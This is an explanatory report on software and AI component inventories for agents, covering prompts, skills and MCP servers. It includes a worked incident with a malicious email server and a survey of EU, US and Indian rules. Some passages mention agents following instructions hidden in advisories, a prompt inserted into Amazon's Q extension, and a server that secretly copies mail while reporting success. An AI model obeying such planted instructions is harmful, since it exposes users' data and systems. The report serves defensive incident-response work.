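It may be safer to leave the malicious text out of the public record. Companies increasingly use agents to read advisories, and an agent could follow an instruction hidden in one. The database could publish the hashes and a plain description, and give the full text only to researchers who ask for it.

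A public identifier makes sense for text that many organisations might load, such as a skill, an instruction file in a popular repository or a tool description. Only the shop uses its system prompt, so if an employee makes a bad edit, an internal incident number attached to the prompt's hash is enough. The shop can then search its logs for every refund decision the agent made while that hash was in use.

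If a prompt is dangerous only with a particular model, an advisory would have to name both, because identifying only the prompt would cause false alarms for agents that use it with other models.

### Searching for the shop's email server

Suppose researchers report at 4 p.m. on 4 December that version 1.5.0 of larkmail-mcp, the shop's email server, secretly steals messages. The shop keeps a dated history of installations, including those on its build machines, so one of its programmers runs this query:

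```
SELECT machine, version, installed, removed, credentials
FROM component_history
WHERE name = 'larkmail-mcp'
  AND version = '1.5.0'
ORDER BY installed;
```

| Machine | Version | Installed | Removed | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's server | 1.5.0 | 2 December, 14:10 | Still installed | support-mail-token |
| Build machine 2291 | 1.5.0 | 3 December, 02:00 | 3 December, 02:06 | test-mail-token, release-key |

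A search of the current inventory would have returned only the first row. The second row is arguably more urgent, because an attacker with the release key might be able to publish an altered version of the shop's own agent. The email server never needed that key. Comet found the same kind of mistake in some of its build jobs, where every step could read keys that only one step needed. The inventory should therefore list the credentials a malicious component could have read, as well as those it was meant to use.

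At 4:40 p.m. the shop stops the email server and then cancels all three credentials. It copies the server's disk before rebuilding the machine, since rebuilding would erase the evidence. It also checks whether anyone used the release key after 2 a.m. on 3 December. The reachability search shows that the mail token could also open the support mailbox.

The malicious version was on the agent's server for 50.5 hours. The shop needs several logs to find out what happened in that time.

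| Question | Where the shop can find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which emails passed through the server? | Tillflow's log of tool calls |
| Did the server send hidden copies? | The mail provider's delivery log |
| Did anyone use the token from another computer? | The mail provider's access log |
| Did the server contact an unfamiliar address? | The shop's network log |
| Whose details were in the emails? | Order records for the order numbers in tillflow's log |

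Tillflow's log would look normal, because a malicious server can return the usual confirmation, as postmark-mcp did. The email server's own log would be unreliable too, because the attacker wrote the program that produces it.

If the agent sends 300 emails a day, about 630 passed through the malicious version. But the token could also read the mailbox, which might hold three years of complaints and addresses. The installation dates limit when the attacker could have used the server, but the stolen messages could be much older. If the mail provider's logs are complete and show that nobody read the mailbox, the shop can warn only the customers who received those 630 emails that their data may have been stolen. If the provider has deleted the logs, the shop has to assume that the attacker read everything in the mailbox.

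## Legal requirements, contracts and actual use

The shop could trace the malicious email server because it had kept a dated record of installations. The main EU and US rules do not clearly require a company like it to keep such a record. Most apply to companies that sell software, and none mentions prompts or skills.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What they must keep | When | Prompts, tools and skills |
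|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | An SBOM of at least the top-level dependencies | From 11 December 2027 | Probably only the code |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named, but part of the system's architecture |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS 4.0) | Companies whose systems handle card data | A list of their custom software and its third-party components | Already | Not named |
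| US medical device law | Makers of "cyber devices" that apply to sell them | An SBOM | Since March 2023 | Software components only |
| US federal purchasing policy | Federal agencies | An inventory of their own software and hardware; supplier SBOMs are optional | Since January 2026 | Not named |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to computer programs. The shop runs its agent but doesn't sell it, so the duty to compile an SBOM would probably fall on the shop's suppliers if they sell in the EU. Those suppliers include Tillworks, which sells the shop's order system.

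The Act defines an SBOM as a record of the components in a product's "software elements", as quoted in SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*. A template library clearly counts, and so would the script in a skill that a supplier ships with its product. But under this definition, suppliers have little reason to list a system prompt, a skill's written instructions or the tool descriptions that a remote server sends.

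The legal minimum also covers only top-level dependencies. In the PromptMink campaign, the top-level dependency was a harmless package used as bait, and the malware was in one of its dependencies. A manufacturer could list only the bait package and still comply.

Customers have no automatic right to see the SBOM. According to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal site, a manufacturer must keep the SBOM in its technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, but doesn't have to publish it. A customer who wants a copy has to ask for one in the contract.

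The European Commission may later specify the SBOM's format and fields. For now, a guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency has become the practical reference (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). It recommends recent versions of CycloneDX or SPDX and calls for hashes, suppliers and dependency relationships.

Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to give an early warning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident within 24 hours and send a full notification within 72 hours. The remaining duties, including the SBOM requirement, start on 11 December 2027. The Commission repeated that date in July in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

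Manufacturers may have to report attacks that use text their SBOMs can leave out. The Act's examples of a severe incident include an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers a manufacturer's updates. An outsider added a prompt to Amazon's Q extension, and the prompt reached users in an official release. A manufacturer would probably have to report a similar attack today, even though its SBOM would not have to list the prompt.

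Trent relays the view that the 24-hour deadline makes a good SBOM necessary in practice, because a manufacturer can't report a flaw quickly if it doesn't know which products contain it. But the 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw. A company with a poor inventory may become aware later, so the deadline alone is a weak incentive to look harder for flaws.

### The AI Act

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation required for high-risk systems. Friedman and Leiserson summarise it as covering architecture, software components, training methods, datasets and their provenance, and testing. Annex IV does not require an AIBOM. Some of the documentation overlaps with the G7's fields, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), so filling in those fields could help a supplier meet some of its duties.

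An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could be. Its provider could hardly describe the architecture without mentioning the prompt and the tools. But a general description of the prompt would be much less useful in an incident than its text, because nobody could compare the description with what was running.

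### US rules, card payments and India

The US government has moved away from requiring proof from software suppliers. On 23 January 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew two earlier policies, which it called "unproven and burdensome". Under OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), each agency decides what assurance it needs and may require a supplier to provide an SBOM on request. It is unclear how many agencies will do so, according to a law firm's alert, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*.

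The memo does not mention models, prompts or tools, but one footnote could help with agents. It says that an agency that requires an SBOM for a cloud platform should ask for one that describes the live production environment. Such an SBOM would show which version of a hosted agent's software was running, not just what its developer had planned to install. It would still omit the prompt unless the agency asked for it.

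Medical devices have a stricter rule. A company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a connected device must provide an SBOM of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. Morgan Lewis notes that the FDA may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. Under most of the other rules, no one reviews the SBOM and a deficient one has no consequence.

The payment card industry's private standard may be the rule that applies most directly to the shop. Friedman and Leiserson quote its requirement for an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. If the shop's refund program handles card data, the shop would have to list that program and the libraries it uses. The requirement does not specify which details to record about each component, and it does not mention models or prompts.

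India's cyber-response agency, CERT-In, extended its technical guidelines on SBOMs to AI systems in July 2025.

### Requiring answers before a format

Friedman and Leiserson propose first requiring producers to know what is in their AI products, answer questions about them and record what they don't know. Producers could keep this information in any form, such as an AIBOM or an internal database. An AIBOM would become mandatory only after people had agreed on its minimum contents. The draft legal wording allows 540 days to settle those contents and another 180 days to put them into purchasing rules, so the process could take about two years.

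In the meantime, a customer could ask whether a newly reported attack affected a product and what the supplier was doing about it. It could also ask about particular sources. For example, a European company might want to know whether a model's training data came from places without data protection rules. The supplier could answer with a signed statement or an outside assessment and keep the full details private.

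The draft contract wording covers components "incorporated into or configured as part of" an AI system. It lists software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services, which is broader than the memo's list of fields, but it does not mention prompts, skills or memory. "Configured" could reasonably include a system prompt, but a customer who wants prompts covered should add the word "prompt" to the contract.

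The main advantage is that customers can start now, even though people in the field "definitely don't agree" on what an AIBOM needs to include, as Leiserson told ReversingLabs. Laws are also hard to revise. Friedman said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he has tried to persuade governments to revisit their security rules every two years, but that European officials expect a rule to last eight. New versions of MCP come out about every eight months. A duty to answer questions would survive such changes better than a fixed list of fields.

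Friedman and Leiserson concede that the customer never sees the records and has to trust the supplier's statement that they exist, although a false statement could have legal consequences. They also concede that a vague duty may give suppliers too little reason to collect good data, and that customers would have to question their suppliers one at a time during an attack. After the Microsoft Agent Framework compromise, a company with 60 suppliers would have had to contact each one and wait for answers, whereas it could have searched 60 up-to-date inventories in minutes.

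One of the memo's own precedents shows how weak signed statements can be. Congress has required federal contractors to certify that they don't use chips from three Chinese companies. Friedman said on the podcast that nobody yet knows how to trace chips that thoroughly, and that compliance looks like a "pinky swear". Training data is easier to copy and mix than chips, so a supplier's promise about where its data came from deserves at least as much doubt.

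The proposal is still a sensible first step, particularly for small customers who could not process an AIBOM. A contract could strengthen it by setting a deadline and allowing tests. The shop could require Tillworks, which runs its order-database server, to name any affected version and the dates it was running within 24 hours. The shop could test this before an emergency by asking about a component it already knows Tillworks uses and timing how long a correct answer takes.

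Friedman has a commercial interest in this field. He advises Spice Labs, which sponsored RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), an episode in which he and the company's founder discussed software supply chains. He has also praised NetRise's SBOM tools in an article by Townsend. Both companies could gain from rules that increase demand for this data. That is a reason to look for independent evidence of the benefits, but not to doubt the memo's frank account of the risks.

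### What companies disclose

Customers of a leading AI company can find out a model's name and usually its retirement date, but they get no hash of a closed model's weights and often little information about its training data. Most of the leading developers that the Future of Life Institute examined did not publish their system prompts. For connectors, the official MCP registry lists a server's publisher and address, but customers have to connect to the server to see its current tool descriptions. Customers could therefore complete only part of an agent inventory for any of these companies' products from public information alone.

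Published AIBOMs are rare. The website State of AI reported that no named company had published one for a system in production by May 2026. It described IBM as the closest, because IBM had released structured information about its Granite 4.0 models as a trial. The page misdates the G7's field list by nine months, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Companies may also keep AIBOMs without publishing them. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to do so, partly in case the government requires them.

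The available surveys do not measure how many companies keep an AIBOM.

| Source of the figures | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lineaje, a software security vendor, June 2025 | 48% of security professionals said their organisations were falling behind on SBOM requirements | Whether the other 52% had complete SBOMs, or faced any requirements |
| Optero, 2026 | 85% of organisations used AI in core operations; 25% had comprehensive visibility into its use | Whether "visibility" included a list of components |

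The first result comes from VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*, which adds that adoption is much lower for inventories of AI models. The second comes from Chickowski (2026) on the news site Dark Reading. Even if every organisation with full visibility used AI in its core operations, at least 60% of all those surveyed would be using AI there without full visibility. But both results rely on people's judgements of their own organisations, and Lineaje sells products in this field.

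Chickowski's interviews are more informative than the percentages. People who follow the industry told her that most vendors can't deliver an AIBOM when asked, and that most security teams wouldn't know what to do with one. She says this evidence is mostly anecdotal and that there are no good figures on actual use.

### Inventories that nobody reads

Some buyers can't get even an ordinary SBOM. Josh Bressers, who hosts Open Source Security and works for Anchore, which sells an SBOM product, said an employee of an aircraft manufacturer told him that its suppliers had refused to provide SBOMs, apparently because their contracts did not require them. Bressers sees more customers requiring SBOMs in contracts, and doubts that companies will produce them without regulation.

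Other companies collect SBOMs and don't use them. Friedman discussed this problem again in a November interview with SecurityWeek. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) summarises Friedman's view that knowing what is inside software is only the beginning, and that organisations need to decide what to do with the data.

In June Friedman had put much of the blame on security vendors. He asked why programs that track vulnerabilities had not started reading SBOMs early on, and said that only one tool for tracking a company's equipment and software could read them. Without software that reads SBOMs, a company has to check them by hand. Suppose the shop receives one from Tillworks each January and files it with the contract. When someone reports a flaw in June, an employee has to remember that the file exists and find it, and after five months it may be out of date.

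Agents make this worse because fewer tools can read the additional entries. Trent notes that current SBOM tools handle prompt templates, model weights and tool definitions poorly. A supplier could record all three, and the customer's software might still ignore them without warning. Before asking for such entries, a customer should load a sample file and check that a search for a skill or a tool finds it.

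An estimated 27,000 organisations check SBOMs with Dependency-Track, so many do use them, but it's unclear how many check the inventories their suppliers send, since a company can also use the program for its own software. Friedman thinks an inventory is useful even before a customer reads it, because the supplier has to find out what is in its own product to compile it. That is plausible, but a supplier could also generate the file automatically and send it without looking at it.

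### Trade secrets, attackers, cost and paperwork

The US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that sell internet-connected vehicles to file an SBOM or a hardware inventory each year, as part of its restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology. It dropped the requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Companies now certify that they have examined their supply chains, and they provide supporting documents on request, according to Morgan Lewis.

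Friedman replies that an SBOM does not have to be public. In Tech Transforms' *Episode 74*, he suggests that suppliers share it privately with customers and mark proprietary details as known unknowns. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that the EU and the US medical device regulator ask for copies for official use but do not require companies to publish them. This answers the objection well for ordinary packages, since few companies gain an advantage by hiding which web library they use. It works less well for models, because a supplier could withhold the training data, lineage and hash. The customer would then learn little beyond a name, but would at least see the gaps before buying.

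Another worry is that an inventory would help attackers choose their targets. Friedman argues that skilled attackers can take a program apart to see its contents, and that automated attacks don't use SBOMs. Both points apply to software that an attacker can download, but they are weaker for a hosted agent, whose components an outsider can't easily inspect. An attacker could use a list of the agent's MCP servers to decide which small developers to attack first, and a list of its credentials to see which of those attacks would be worthwhile. A supplier should therefore restrict access to an agent's inventory more tightly than access to a package list, and keep permissions in a separate file.

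The two sides of the dispute over cost have offered few numbers. The budget office called the old federal process burdensome without estimating its cost. On the other side, a speaker in the Tech Transforms episode predicted that SBOMs would save an organisation thousands of hours a year. Much of the cost depends on how consistent the requests are. If 30 customers ask for 30 different sets of fields, a supplier has to map its data 30 times, which is why Friedman and Leiserson want agreement on a minimum before governments require a format.

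Customers can also raise costs by asking for data they won't use. Friedman recalled a government customer who wanted a list that included even the load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers. Whoever wrote the application probably didn't know which load balancer the cloud provider used, and Friedman wondered what the customer would have done with the answer. A customer could likewise consider how it would use each field in an agent's inventory. For example, a manifest hash is worth requesting if a program will check it every night, but not if it will only be stored.

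The budget office's main complaint was that the old rules put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Friedman and Leiserson partly agree, saying that AIBOMs alone do not significantly improve a customer's security. But in the same memo that withdrew the rules, the office told every agency to keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. So it objects to making all suppliers follow one process, but still expects the owner of a system to know what is in it.
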